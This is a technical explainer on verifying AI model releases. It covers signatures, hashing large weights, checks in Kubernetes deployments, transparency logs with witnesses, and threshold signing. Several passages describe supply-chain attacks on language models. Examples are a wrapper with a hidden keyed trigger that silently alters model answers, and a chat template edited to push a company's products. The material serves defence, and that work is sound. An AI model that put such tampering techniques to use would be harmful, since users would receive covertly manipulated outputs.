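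Like a hash or a public key, the expected identity has to come from somewhere other than the download page. IBM's *Signature verification*, a page of instructions for its Granite models, gives the e-mail address under which IBM signs them and includes it in the command users run. The page is on IBM's website, so an attacker who rewrote the model card on Hugging Face would have to change that site too.

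Names on a model hub don't reliably identify a model's real developer. Maruseac pointed out in the OpenSSF podcast that several Hugging Face accounts offer Llama models. One belongs to Meta, which develops Llama, while others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to demonstrate the problem.

A user who can't find an independent source for the signer's identity can record the identity on the first release and require it on later ones. This leaves the first download unchecked, but unlike a recorded hash, the identity can also be used to check later versions.

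Under CoSAI's approach, users can also trust an author less after a signed claim turns out to be false. No central body has to approve publishers, but every organisation must keep its own list and update it when a publisher changes accounts.

Users can also leave the check to the hub. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that hubs verify each signature on upload and show the result on the model's page. This would catch a release altered on its way to the hub. But an intruder who controls the hub could show the same result beside an altered model, so users worried about that kind of attack need to run the check themselves.

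### Files left outside the signature

A signer can leave files out of the manifest, but the signature then doesn't protect them. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation, this option is meant for files that don't affect the model's behaviour or that the publisher won't distribute. The documentation's example leaves out README.md, which usually contains the model card. The program can't determine which files affect behaviour, so the signer has to decide.

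If the maintainers leave the chat template out of the signed manifest, users also have to skip it when they verify the release, or the manifests won't match. An attacker could then add an instruction to the template telling the model to recommend a certain company's products. The configuration and the tokenizer need the same protection as the weights, because a tokenizer that splits text differently changes the network's input, and a configuration file can change how the program runs the network. Program code in the repository needs protection even more, since it may run with the user's full permissions.

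*Conjunctive Poisoning*, the 2026 study mentioned earlier, shows what an attacker can do with files that the signature doesn't cover. It examines two text files that surround a model in an application. The wrapper is a script that prepares the prompt and edits the model's answer before the user sees it, and the metadata file holds settings for the wrapper. In the study's test of partial signing, the signature covered items such as the weights or the software package, but neither of these files.

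The attacker hides a marker in the wrapper and puts two values in the metadata file. The first is a code computed from the marker and a secret key, and the second is a hash of the wrapper's text. When the application runs, the wrapper recomputes both values. If both match, it alters the model's answer. Otherwise, it passes the answer on unchanged. Neither file contains a readable condition such as "if the user asks about banks, add this sentence", so someone who inspects each file separately is unlikely to notice the attack.

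The researchers used harmless alterations, such as adding a banner or a disclaimer. In tests on five recent models, the alteration reached the final output in 91% to 100% of cases without a defence, and in 75% to 82% with partial signing. Ten other models gave similar results. It isn't clear why partial signing would reduce the rate, since the signature didn't cover the files the attacker changed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* attributes rates below 100% to the formatting, parsing and filtering of outputs, so the drop is poor evidence that partial signing helps.

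Ordinary performance tests would probably miss the attack, since accuracy on a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%. A demonstration application that the researchers uploaded to Hugging Face triggered no security warning.

The attack's practical weakness is that the secret key isn't in the published files. Someone has to supply it where the application runs, and an attacker who can do that already has some access to the victim's system. In the experiments, a wrapper with a readable trigger also altered the output without a key, but a scanner can find such a trigger.

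The researchers argued from how signatures work that signing the complete bundle would prevent the attack, but they did not test this. The argument holds if somebody changes the wrapper after the publisher signs, because the bundle's hash will no longer match. However, the attacker in the study is a developer who republishes a good model with a malicious wrapper. That developer could sign the whole bundle under their own name, and only users who required the original publisher's identity would reject it.

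Files can also change after the user has verified and installed them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* proposes a filter that hashes the wrapper during use, compares it with a trusted hash and records which version handled each request. In the researchers' tests, the filter blocked the modified wrapper and added less than 0.5% to the response time. The filter would not help if the trusted hash came from a malicious wrapper.

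### From version 1.0 to version 2

Version 1.0 of model_signing was released on 4 April 2025. NVIDIA had begun signing the models in its NGC Catalog a month earlier, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking a model when it reaches a hub, when a team selects it for an application and when somebody uses it to build another model.

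The developers tried several signature formats before settling on one for version 1.0, and some early users had already adopted a format that the release dropped. Maruseac said the formal specification was written partly because of this incompatibility and partly because all the existing tools used Python. The OMS specification, published in June 2025, lets developers write compatible tools in other languages without copying the original program. Version 1.1 followed in about October 2025 and added support for hardware keys. When Maruseac spoke to OpenSSF in 2026, version 1.2 was due soon and version 2 was still in planning.

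The main change planned for version 2 is a single file that can hold many attestations, or signed statements about the model. An OMS file can currently hold only one, so a publisher who also wants to sign a test score, a list of training data, or a statement that one model is a compressed copy of another needs a separate file for each. Maruseac expects that a model with a long history could have a few files of weights and tens of files of attestations.

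*How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a proposal by ralphbean on the project's GitHub page, follows one model from its producer to a hub and then to a company that uses it. The producer signs the model and adds two attestations about its components and how it was built. The hub adds a signature, and the company's security and quality teams add their own signatures and findings. At the end, two model files have eight signature and attestation files beside them. The proposal would put all eight in one text file, each on its own line. The company's server could then check that file for approval from both teams before running the model.

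If the publisher's signature covered the shared file, each new line would change the file's hash and break the signature. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean therefore argues for leaving the file out of the signature and signing each attestation separately.

When each signature is on its own line of the file, someone who controls a copy can delete a line and the remaining signatures will still be valid. Maruseac named this as a drawback of the format, and the developers had not yet agreed on a final design. Under ralphbean's proposal, users would require particular attestations from particular signers, and a missing one would block the model. This works for a document that users know to expect, such as a security team's approval, but it can't reveal that someone has deleted a warning about the model that users never knew existed.

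## Hashing very large models and checking them at download

A model's attestations fit in small files, even when there are many of them. The weights are much larger, and checking them against the signed manifest requires reading and hashing every byte. In the *Sentry* experiments, a graphics processor (GPU) signed a 558-byte statement in about 9 milliseconds. Hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash procedure.

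OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature each time somebody uses the model. A company that starts the same model on fifty servers would therefore have to hash it fifty times.

### Checking after the download or during it

Let S be the size of the model, b the rate at which it downloads, and r the rate at which the user's computer can hash it. A program that downloads everything and then hashes it takes S/b + S/r. IBM's instructions for its Granite models follow this order, with the user fetching all the files with Git and then running the verify command. A program that hashes each piece as it arrives takes about max(S/b, S/r), because it hashes one piece while the next downloads.

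A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each is 140 GB. Downloading it at 0.5 GB per second takes 280 seconds, and hashing it at 1 GB per second takes 140 seconds. The total is 420 seconds if the file is hashed after the download and 280 if it is hashed during the download. At 2 GB per second, the download takes only 70 seconds, so hashing is the slower step and the totals fall to 210 and 140 seconds. Faster hashing would reduce both of these totals, but on the slower connection it would save no time if the file is already hashed during the download.

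A file's hash can't be computed until the last byte arrives, so the program must not load the file before it is complete. If the program fetches model.sig and checks its signature first, it can check each file's hash as soon as that file finishes downloading. With example-7b, it could then stop after a bad first weight file instead of downloading another 7 GB.

Kliukovkin (2026) timed both methods in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*. The tests ran on a rented Amazon server with 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to about 131 MB per second. The files came from a store on the same machine, so internet speed did not affect the timings. They were almost entirely random data, sized to match models of 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters.

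| Median time in seconds | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download without a check | 1.4 | 190.3 | 2,220.4 |
| Hashing during the download | 2.3 | 190.4 | 2,219.8 |
| Hashing after the download | 3.3 | 203.6 | 3,406.8 |

For the two larger sizes, hashing during the download changed the total by less than 0.1%. Hashing afterwards added 7% at 14 GB and 53% at 140 GB. (Kliukovkin draws no conclusion from the 2 GB files, because their download times varied by more than the hashing cost.)

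The jump from 7% to 53% comes from the disk. The 14 GB file still fitted in the server's memory after the download, so hashing it took only another 13 seconds, or about 1 GB per second. The 140 GB file didn't fit, so the program had to read it from the disk again. That took 1,186 seconds, or 118 MB per second, which is close to the disk's limit. In practice, r is the speed of the storage or the hash procedure, whichever is slower.

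The figure of 0.1% also depends on this slow disk. The large file arrived at about 63 MB per second, so the processor had plenty of time to hash it. With a disk and network that deliver several gigabytes per second, a single SHA-256 calculation would slow the download.

### Serial and parallel hashing

SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks. It starts from a fixed value and mixes in each block in turn. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so 64 cores can't hash a single file any faster than one core can. Different cores can hash different files at the same time, though. At 1 GB per second per core, two cores can hash the two weight files of example-7b in 7 seconds instead of 14, if the disk can supply 2 GB per second.

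A Merkle tree lets a program divide the work of hashing a single file. The program cuts the file into chunks, hashes them in any order on as many cores as it has, and combines the results in pairs. *Sentry* uses chunks of 8,192 bytes, which gives about 1.7 million chunks for 14 GB of weights. Combining their 32-byte hashes requires hashing about 109 MB more, which adds less than 1% to the work.

The root of the tree differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash and depends on the chunk size. The publisher and the user therefore have to compute it the same way, and the signed statement should specify the procedure.

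An early timing table from Sigstore lists 1.8 seconds for verifying falcon-7b, a 14 GB model. That is almost 8 GB per second, which suggests parallel hashing of files that were already in memory or on very fast storage. Just reading the files from the disk in Kliukovkin's tests would have taken nearly two minutes.

*Sentry* also offers lattice hashing, which adds the chunk hashes together instead of arranging them in a tree. With the toy values from the earlier examples, 44 + 25 + 57 + 40 = 166, which leaves a remainder of 69 when divided by 97. If the configuration's hash changes from 57 to 78, the new total is 69 − 57 + 78 = 90, and the program doesn't have to hash the other files again. The program includes each chunk's position in its hash because an attacker could otherwise rearrange the chunks without changing the total.

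This suits training data, which programs usually shuffle and often combine from several publishers. *Sentry* keeps a running total for each publisher and compares it with that publisher's signed value at the end. In tests with small batches, the check took 13% of the time spent loading and preparing an image dataset, compared with 41% on an ordinary processor. For a text dataset, the shares were 5% and 76%. But the total is complete only after every item has passed through. By then the program has already trained on the data, so the user has to throw that training away if the check fails.

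### Hashing on the processor that runs the model

Large models usually run on GPUs, which have thousands of small computing units. Some systems load the weights from storage directly into GPU memory, and checking them on the CPU would require passing them through main memory first. *Sentry* instead hashes the weights once they are in GPU memory. Each GPU thread hashes one chunk at a time, and a second routine combines the hashes into a single root hash.

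PyTorch scatters a model's layers across GPU memory, so *Sentry* compares three ways of hashing them. Copying the layers into one continuous block needs spare memory as large as the model, which is 8.6 GB for GPT2-XL. Hashing each layer separately needs only 54 MB and shows which layers have changed, but it is slow for models with many layers. Hashing all the layers in place, using a table of addresses, also needs 54 MB and was usually the fastest.

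The main tests used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. For comparison, the researchers ran Sigstore's serial method on a 64-core AMD processor. The GPU was up to 269 times as fast on GPT2-XL with the SHA-3 hash function. With SHA-256, which model_signing uses by default, the gain was smaller, from 1.1 to 30 times, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. An A100, a data-centre GPU, reached a gain of 52 times on GPT2-XL.

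The GPU accounts for only part of these gains, because the baseline hashed the model as a single stream. A tree would have let the AMD processor use its other cores too. GPT2-XL was the largest model tested, so the results don't show how the method performs at 14 GB or 140 GB. The direct loading also ran in a compatibility mode that still passes the data through ordinary memory.

*Sentry* assumes that an attacker can alter the files anywhere before they reach GPU memory, but that the computer running the check has not been compromised. It copies the private key into GPU memory during signing, so the key cannot be kept in a hardware device that never releases it. The hash covers only the weights, so the user still needs a separate check for the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template. If the weights come in a pickle file, malicious code in the file can run during loading, before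 the weights are checked.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a program, optimised for Intel GPUs, that can hash models too large for one GPU's memory. It loads one chunk at a time, hashes it and frees the memory before loading the next. It then builds the tree from the chunk hashes and compares the root with the expected value. Several GPUs can also share the work.

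The two Intel Labs researchers claim that checking a 100 GB model takes seconds instead of minutes, and they give a figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. These claims are better read as design targets than as benchmark results like *Sentry*'s. The researchers say that the connection into the GPU carries 32 GB per second. At that rate, each gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds to arrive, and a 140 GB model takes more than four seconds, even if the disk can keep up.

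The design is also meant to produce evidence that the check ran on genuine, isolated hardware. It relies on Intel's Trust Domain Extensions, which shield a virtual machine from whoever operates the server, and on a planned extension of that protection to GPUs. Without the GPU extension, the program offers faster hashing but no hardware evidence. Users would no longer have to trust the server's operator once the extension was in place, but they would have to trust the processor, the GPU and the infrastructure used to verify both.

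### Where the check has to take place

Companies with many servers can't rely on someone running the verify command by hand. Many of them use Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts and stops programs across a group of machines. Before a program starts, a component called an admission controller can inspect its settings and reject it, for example if its container image (the package that holds the program and its files) has no valid signature.

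KServe, an open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes, usually downloads the model after the admission controller's inspection. A helper program called the storage initializer fetches the files just before the model server starts, so the controller receives only an address, such as hf://example-lab/example-7b.

A model can change between approval and download. The controller might look up the model at 9:00, find a valid signature and approve the start. If a thief with a maintainer's token uploads new weights at 9:01, the storage initializer will download bytes at 9:02 that the controller never approved. Pinning the commit would stop this thief but not a mirror that serves altered files, so some program still has to hash the files after they arrive.

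Container images avoid the problem when the settings identify them by hash, because the software that fetches an image can check it against that hash. Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* extends this method to other files by letting a program attach them as a read-only image. Kliukovkin used this feature to write oci+native, a new delivery method for KServe. The admission controller can check the model's hash and signature in advance, although current tools need extra configuration to find the reference.

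Each server also keeps a copy of the image. When Kliukovkin started the 140 GB model from this copy, it gave its first prediction after 11.7 seconds, compared with 2,442 seconds when KServe downloaded the files from storage again. The first delivery to a server was slower, taking 4,586 seconds compared with 2,319, because the software writes the image to disk and then unpacks it.

Most models on KServe are still loose files at a web or storage address. Kliukovkin proposes that the storage initializer check these files, since no other part of KServe handles every byte of the download. The company would specify an expected hash, a required signer or both. If the hash is wrong, the signature is missing or the checking program crashes, the model doesn't start. An attacker who deletes model.sig could keep the model offline but could not get an altered one accepted. The rules would also name the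 expected model and, where possible, its version, so that an old release with a valid signature isn't accepted as the current one.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an existing alternative, the Model Validation Operator, which checks a signed model already in storage the servers can reach, such as a shared volume or a cloud folder. The operator works with any platform, but Kliukovkin objects that it can't observe KServe's own downloads or require a particular hash.

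At the time of Kliukovkin's study, in July 2026, KServe's developers had merged oci+native but were still reviewing oci+fetch, a method for older systems in which the storage initializer downloads the image itself. The checks in the storage initializer were only a proposal, and their first version would not cover oci+fetch, even though no admission controller can verify the files that method delivers. Nobody had yet measured how much overhead the signature check adds to hashing. *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026) introduced that version on 29 April, before the study, so users should check which of these methods their own version includes.

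### Changes between the check and the use

Even when a program checks the right bytes, the file can change after the program reads them. In Spoczynski and Melara's PyTorch example, the loader reads the model file to hash it, then opens the same file again to load the model. Someone who swaps the file between the two reads can get an unchecked model loaded. A loader can prevent this by using the bytes it has just hashed, or by first making a copy that nobody else can change. A cloud folder carries a similar risk because the model server may fetch the files again after the check.

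Kliukovkin's proposal has a similar gap. The model server has read-only access to the checked files, but another program running alongside it, or an administrator, might be able to alter them. If the model server crashes and restarts by itself, the storage initializer doesn't run again, and the server loads the files without another check. Kliukovkin leaves repeated checks to future work.

*Sentry* narrows the gap by hashing the copy the model will run from, so an attacker would have to alter GPU memory after the check. It recommends checking before every use, and cites a ByteDance intern who sabotaged the company's internal models. How practical this is depends mostly on the storage. On the disk in Kliukovkin's tests, each new check of a 140 GB model would take about 20 minutes.

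## Public logs of signatures and the witnesses that watch them

A user who repeats the check still learns only that the expected identity signed the files, not whether the maintainers know about that signature. Suppose a thief takes over the login account of one maintainer of example-lab/example-7b, signs an altered release and sends it to a single hospital through a mirror. The hospital's check succeeds, and the five maintainers see nothing unusual because the files on the hub haven't changed. A dishonest maintainer could do the same with their own account.

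A transparency log is a public record of signatures, designed so that others can detect if an entry is removed or altered. The hospital's software accepts a release only if it comes with proof that its signature is in the log. The thief must either publish the signature in the log, where the maintainers can find it, or send a release that the software will reject. If the software doesn't require this proof, the thief can skip the log.

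The log makes this attack detectable but doesn't prevent it. Its operator can't tell that somebody has stolen the account, so they record the thief's signature like any other. Valsorda, who describes adding such a log to a public key server, explains that the protection works only if somebody who can judge an entry eventually checks it. By then, the hospital may have been using the altered model for a week.

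Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains why maintainers should monitor the log continuously instead of relying on other traces of a compromised release process, such as build records. An attacker can hide those traces, and they help only if someone notices them.

For example-7b, a monitoring program would search the log for the five maintainers' identities and compare each entry with a list of their releases. It should compare hashes as well as dates, because if an intruder alters the weights on the release server just before a planned release, the log will still contain one new entry on the expected day. Only a hash that the maintainers computed on another machine would reveal the change. The program would not find a lookalike account's signatures, because they appear under a different identity.

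### Proving that an entry is in the log

The log's entries form a Merkle tree, just as the files in a release do. This example uses the same toy hash as before and a log with six entries. A number again represents each entry's contents.

| Entry | Contents | Leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Another project's release | 10 | 71 |
| 2. Another project's release | 33 | 38 |
| 3. The genuine example-7b release | 54 | 88 |
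| 4. Another project's release | 5 | 36 |
| 5. The thief's altered release | 70 | 6 |
| 6. Another project's release | 22 | 58 |

The three pairs of leaves combine to 44, 68 and 14. The first two combine to 43. To combine 43 and 14, we calculate 2 × 43 + 5 × 14 + 3 = 159 and take the remainder after dividing by 97, which gives a root of 62. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed record is called a checkpoint.

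An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree behind a checkpoint. For entry 3, it consists of the neighbouring leaf (36), the node over the first pair (44) and the node over the last pair (14). The user's software computes the entry's own leaf, 88, and combines it with 36 to get 68. It then combines 44 with 68 to get 43, and 43 with 14 to get 62. The result matches the signed root, so the entry is in the log.

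Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so 30 hashes are enough for 2^30 entries, or about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 960 bytes. The maintainers can store it beside the release, and users can check it without contacting the log.

The software must also check that the entry belongs to the release. Cosign, Sigstore's program for signing containers and other software, had a flaw in this check until January 2026. OSV's *GO-2026-4309* (2026) records that it accepted any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-22703*, a specially made bundle could pass even if its log entry didn't include the file's hash, the signature or the public key. A thief could have attached somebody else's entry to an altered release, and the real owner's monitoring program would have found nothing. Versions 2.6.2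 and 3.0.4 fixed the flaw.

An inclusion proof, like a signature, doesn't show that a release is current. The withdrawn March release from the earlier example has a valid proof too.

### Proving that the log has only grown

An operator could delete the thief's entry after the hospital has accepted it and sign a new root for the remaining entries. A consistency proof guards against this by showing that a later tree begins with all the entries of an earlier one, in the same order.

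Suppose a monitoring program recorded the log when it had three entries. The root was then 46, the combination of the first pair's node (44) and the third leaf (88). The log now has six entries and a root of 62. The proof contains 44, 88, 36 and 14. The program combines 44 and 88 to get the old root, 46. It then combines 88 with 36 to get 68, 44 with 68 to get 43, and 43 with 14 to get the new root, 62. Both calculations use 44 and 88, which cover the first three entries, so those entries can't have changed.

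If the operator changes entry 2 from 33 to 34, the first pair's node changes from 44 to 79 and the root of the six-entry log becomes 8. A valid proof must now produce both the old root, 46, and the new root, 8. A proof containing 44 produces 46 and 62, while one containing 79 produces 19 and 8. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find values that satisfy both calculations. For a billion entries, the proof needs at most 31 hashes.

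### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can leave the old entries alone and add different new entries for different readers. In the example, the hospital receives a log with the thief's entry in fifth place and the root 62. The maintainers receive a log with a harmless entry in fifth place, with contents 12, and the root 76. Both logs extend the three-entry version correctly, so both pass the consistency check. Neither the hospital nor the maintainers will notice the difference unless they compare roots.

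This is a split view of the log. An intruder who steals the log's signing key can create one without the operator's knowledge. Trail of Bits writes that nobody can hide an entry once it is in the log, but that is true only if everyone sees the same log. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* lists global consistency as a separate guarantee, in addition to letting users detect changes and only adding entries.

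Users could compare roots with each other, but an attacker who controls the hospital's internet connection can block those messages. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed having independent witnesses sign each statement before users accept it. The hospital's software already has the witnesses' public keys, so it can check their signatures without contacting anyone.

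Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* specification, a witness stores the latest checkpoint it has signed for each log. The log's operator sends the witness a new checkpoint with a consistency proof from the last size the witness signed. The witness checks the operator's signature, the old size and the proof. If all three are correct, it saves the new checkpoint and returns its own signature, called a cosignature.

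A witness that has signed root 62 for a log of six entries will refuse to sign root 76 for a log of the same size. It will also refuse any later checkpoint built on 76, because no valid proof connects that checkpoint to 62. To deceive both the hospital and the maintainers, the operator needs enough witnesses to sign each version.

The witness has to check and save each checkpoint as one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, it might approve checkpoints for 100 and 110 entries at the same time, save the larger and then overwrite it with the smaller. Its saved checkpoint would no longer cover the last ten entries, and the operator could get it to sign a checkpoint with ten different entries in their place.

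### One signature from thousands of witnesses

If thousands of witnesses signed separately, a user would have to download and check thousands of signatures. CoSi, a protocol by Syta and colleagues, combines their signatures into one. It uses arithmetic in which raising a fixed number G to a secret power is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the power from the result. Calculations with the powers wrap around at a large prime number.

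Each witness i has a secret key xᵢ and publishes the public key Xᵢ = G^xᵢ. The combined key X is the product of all the public keys. To sign a statement S, such as a checkpoint, the witnesses and a leader (here the log's operator) take four steps.

1. Each witness chooses a new random number vᵢ and sends the leader a commitment, Vᵢ = G^vᵢ.
2. The leader multiplies the commitments to get V and computes a shared challenge, c = H(V ‖ S). H is a hash function, and ‖ means that the two inputs are joined.
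3. Each witness returns a response, rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ.
4. The leader adds the responses to get r. The collective signature is the pair (c, r).

To check the signature, a user computes V′ = G^r × X^c and accepts if H(V′ ‖ S) equals c. This works because r is the sum of all the vᵢ minus c times the sum of all the xᵢ, so multiplying G^r by X^c cancels the part with the secret keys and leaves V.

An example with two witnesses and small numbers shows the calculation. Let G be 2, with products reduced to their remainder after division by 23 and exponents to their remainder after division by 11. The secret keys 3 and 5 give the public keys 8 and 9, whose product is 72, so the combined key is 3. The random numbers 4 and 6 give the commitments 16 and 18, whose product is 288, so the combined commitment is 12. If the challenge is 7, the responses are 5 and 4, which add to 9. The user computes 2^9 × 3^7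 and gets 12, which matches the combined commitment.

CoSi requires each witness to sign its own public key to prove that it holds the matching secret key. Without this rule, the second witness could wait until the first has published 8 and then publish 4 instead of 9. The combined key would be 8 × 4 = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9, or 2^5. The second witness knows the power 5 and could sign alone for both. In general, a cheating witness publishes G^x divided by the victim's key, which cancels that key from the product. With numbers of realistic size, the cheating witness wouldn't know the secret key for the public key it published, so it couldn't produce the required signature.

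To spread the work, the leader arranges the witnesses in a tree, and each one combines the values from those below it and passes the result up. If some witnesses are offline, the signature lists them and the user's software leaves those witnesses' keys out of X. The signature takes up less than 100 bytes when nearly all the witnesses take part. Separate 64-byte signatures from 8,192 witnesses would total about half a megabyte.

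The researchers tested the protocol with 8,192 simulated witnesses on up to 32 machines, with an artificial round-trip delay of 200 milliseconds between any two witnesses. Signing took slightly more than 2 seconds on average and always less than 3. Collecting separate signatures was faster for small groups but became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. One team ran all the simulated witnesses, so the test doesn't measure how reliably thousands of independent organisations would respond.

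### Forging the collective signature

*On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures* (Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest leader can forge a CoSi signature by running several signing sessions at once. CoSi had no formal proof of security. The paper found the same weakness in every two-round scheme of this type then known, including some whose published proofs contained errors.

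Suppose a dishonest log operator opens 15 sessions in which the witnesses are to sign a harmless checkpoint. The operator collects their commitments but doesn't yet send any challenges. The product of the commitments is W, and the challenge for a forged checkpoint S* would be c* = H(W ‖ S*).

The operator also contributes a commitment to each session and can try many values for it, each of which gives a different challenge. It looks for one challenge per session such that all 15 add up to c*. The witnesses respond to these challenges as usual. The sum of their responses equals what they would have sent for the forged checkpoint, so the operator only has to add its own part.

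Finding suitable challenges takes about 2^62 steps with 15 sessions, which Drijvers and colleagues consider feasible on a modern computing cluster. With 127 sessions, it takes fewer than 2^45 steps. Cryptographers later found a faster method for attackers who can open more than about 256 sessions.

This defeats the purpose of witnesses, since the dishonest operator they are supposed to watch is also the leader. The researchers did prove CoSi secure, under standard assumptions, if each witness finishes one session before starting the next and has proved that it holds its key. But a witness that serves many logs with one key would have to make all of them wait for the slowest. The researchers also proposed a replacement, mBCJ, with which 16,384 simulated signers produced a signature in about 2 seconds. *MuSig2*, by Nick, Ruffing and Seurin, objected that mBCJ signatures are more than twice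 as large as ordinary ones of this type, and proposed another two-round scheme.

The witness networks now in use avoid the problem by having each witness sign separately, so there is no shared challenge to manipulate and a slow witness doesn't hold up the others. Under the specification *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the user's software requires a minimum number of valid cosignatures from witnesses it knows.

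A separate cosignature, including its 8-byte timestamp, takes 72 bytes with the older of the two permitted methods and 2,428 bytes with the newer one, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Ten witnesses therefore add 720 or 24,280 bytes, which is negligible next to a 14 GB model. CoSi's compact signatures would save much more space with thousands of witnesses, but today's networks don't need that many to make a split view difficult.

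Witness networks are still young. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a working witness for test logs. Its operators warn that the witness may well have bugs and that its alarms don't page anyone. It automatically updates its list of logs from a shared directory every 15 minutes. Witness networks can't accept every volunteer, because an attacker could then register enough fake witnesses to approve a split view.

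### What the witnesses agree on

If the hospital's software requires cosignatures from five of ten witnesses, the operator can show one version of the log to five of them and another version to the rest. Both versions can get five cosignatures even if all ten witnesses are honest, because each witness sees a log that has only grown.

Requiring seven cosignatures from the ten witnesses prevents this if at most three witnesses are dishonest. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, so at least one shared member is honest and won't sign two conflicting versions. Syta and colleagues note that the general rule is the same as in Byzantine consensus: with 3f + 1 witnesses, of whom at most f are dishonest, users should require 2f + 1 cosignatures.

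The witnesses thus agree that the log has one history, but the operator decides which entries to accept and in what order. The operator can also refuse the maintainers' next release or switch the log off. If a faulty operator has divided the witnesses between two versions, they have no procedure for voting on which to keep, so the log may be unable to get seven cosignatures. A full consensus protocol lets its participants choose the next record even if the computer proposing it fails.

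A cosignature also doesn't show that an entry is legitimate. The witnesses will sign a checkpoint that includes the thief's entry, because adding it didn't change any earlier entries. Only someone who knows what the maintainers released can recognise that entry as false.

The operator may also try to keep the maintainers from seeing the entry in time. Sigsum (2021), a project that designs transparency logs, described how an operator could do this without a split view. The operator gets every checkpoint cosigned but keeps giving the monitoring program an old one, or passes on new ones very slowly. The hospital accepts the thief's release because the release comes with a proof against a recent cosigned checkpoint. Meanwhile, the monitoring program receives a valid log that seems to have little activity, and nobody has signed anything that would prove misconduct.

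A timestamp in each cosignature partly solves the problem, because a monitoring program can raise an alarm if the newest checkpoint is several hours old. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* suggests that monitoring programs may also need cosignatures from more witnesses than ordinary users do, but it doesn't settle how they would get them.

### Sigstore's log in 2025 and 2026

Sigstore released Rekor v2, a redesigned version of its log, in October 2025. It stores entries in fixed files called tiles, which are easy to copy and to read in bulk. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, it also processes requests in batches, so a signer waits a few seconds for a reply. The developers accept the delay because batching lets the log handle more requests and makes witnessing possible.

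Rekor version 2 no longer supplies the signed time that shows whether a short-lived certificate was still valid. Signers get that time from a separate timestamp service, which users must now trust as well. Version 2 also drops the old search index, but maintainers can use a program called rekor-monitor to look for their identities in the log. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* notes that Sigstore starts a new log each year and freezes the old one, which limits the size of each log.

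Version 2 launched without built-in witnessing, which Sigstore said would follow soon. Sigstore's release notes for version 2.0.1, published on 10 November 2025, include the line "Enable log witnessing", which means the software supports witnesses. It is unclear whether independent witnesses now cosign the public log's checkpoints, and users would benefit only if their own software required those cosignatures.

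In a report for the first quarter of 2026, Sigstore (2026) expected version 2 to become the default in the coming months. It also reported work on a website, funded by OpenSSF, for monitoring the log. By late July, however, Sigstore had announced that version 1 would remain the default "for the foreseeable future". Version 2 requires changes to users' software, and the move to signatures that withstand quantum computers will require further changes. Sigstore wants to avoid disrupting users before it has to.

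Signers can still choose version 2, which runs as a public service. If the maintainers of example-7b sign through Sigstore's public service with its default settings, their signatures go into the older log. They can monitor that log for stolen identities, but it lacks version 2's built-in witnessing, so they depend more on its operators to show everyone the same entries.

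## Requiring several maintainers to approve a change

The five maintainers of example-lab/example-7b can learn from a transparency log that a thief has signed a release with one of their accounts, but by then somebody may already be using the release. With threshold approval, one account is not enough, because the user's software accepts a change only if at least k of n named people have signed it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a release needs signatures from any three of the five maintainers.

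### Choosing the threshold

If a release needs signatures from k of n maintainers, a thief needs k keys to publish an altered release, and the maintainers can lose up to n − k keys and still publish. Raising k therefore makes an attack harder but reduces the number of keys the maintainers can lose. A stolen laptop gives the thief a key and may also leave its owner without one, if there is no other copy. The last column of the table shows what happens if two maintainers lose their keys this way.

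| Rule | Keys a thief needs | Keys the maintainers can lose | After two such thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 3 | The thief can publish |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 2 | Only the maintainers can publish |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 1 | Nobody can publish |

Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that thieves get enough keys to approve a change is 2.3% under 2-of-5, 0.12% under 3-of-5 and 0.003% under 4-of-5. If each key also has a 5% chance of being lost, the chance that releases stop is 0.003% under 2-of-5, 0.12% under 3-of-5 and 2.3% under 4-of-5.

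In practice, key thefts are often connected. If all five maintainers install the same infected program, a thief may get five keys as easily as one. A maintainer who is ill or refuses to sign affects releases the same way a lost key does, so if four of five signatures are required, two people can block every release.

The rule also fails if maintainers sign whatever a colleague sends them. A thief who controls one maintainer's laptop could send the other four the hash of an altered file, and would need only two of them to sign it without checking the file.

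### Which release is current

Extra signatures don't stop an intruder at the hub from serving the withdrawn March release again, because three maintainers did sign it. The Update Framework (TUF) is a public specification for preventing this. Work on it began in late 2009, building on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing software on Linux. TUF can distribute any kind of file, including model weights.

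TUF divides signing among four main roles. Each role has its own keys and threshold, and signs a small file with a version number and an expiry date.

| Role | What its file contains | Where its keys should be |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and threshold of every role | Offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file users may install | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | Offline |
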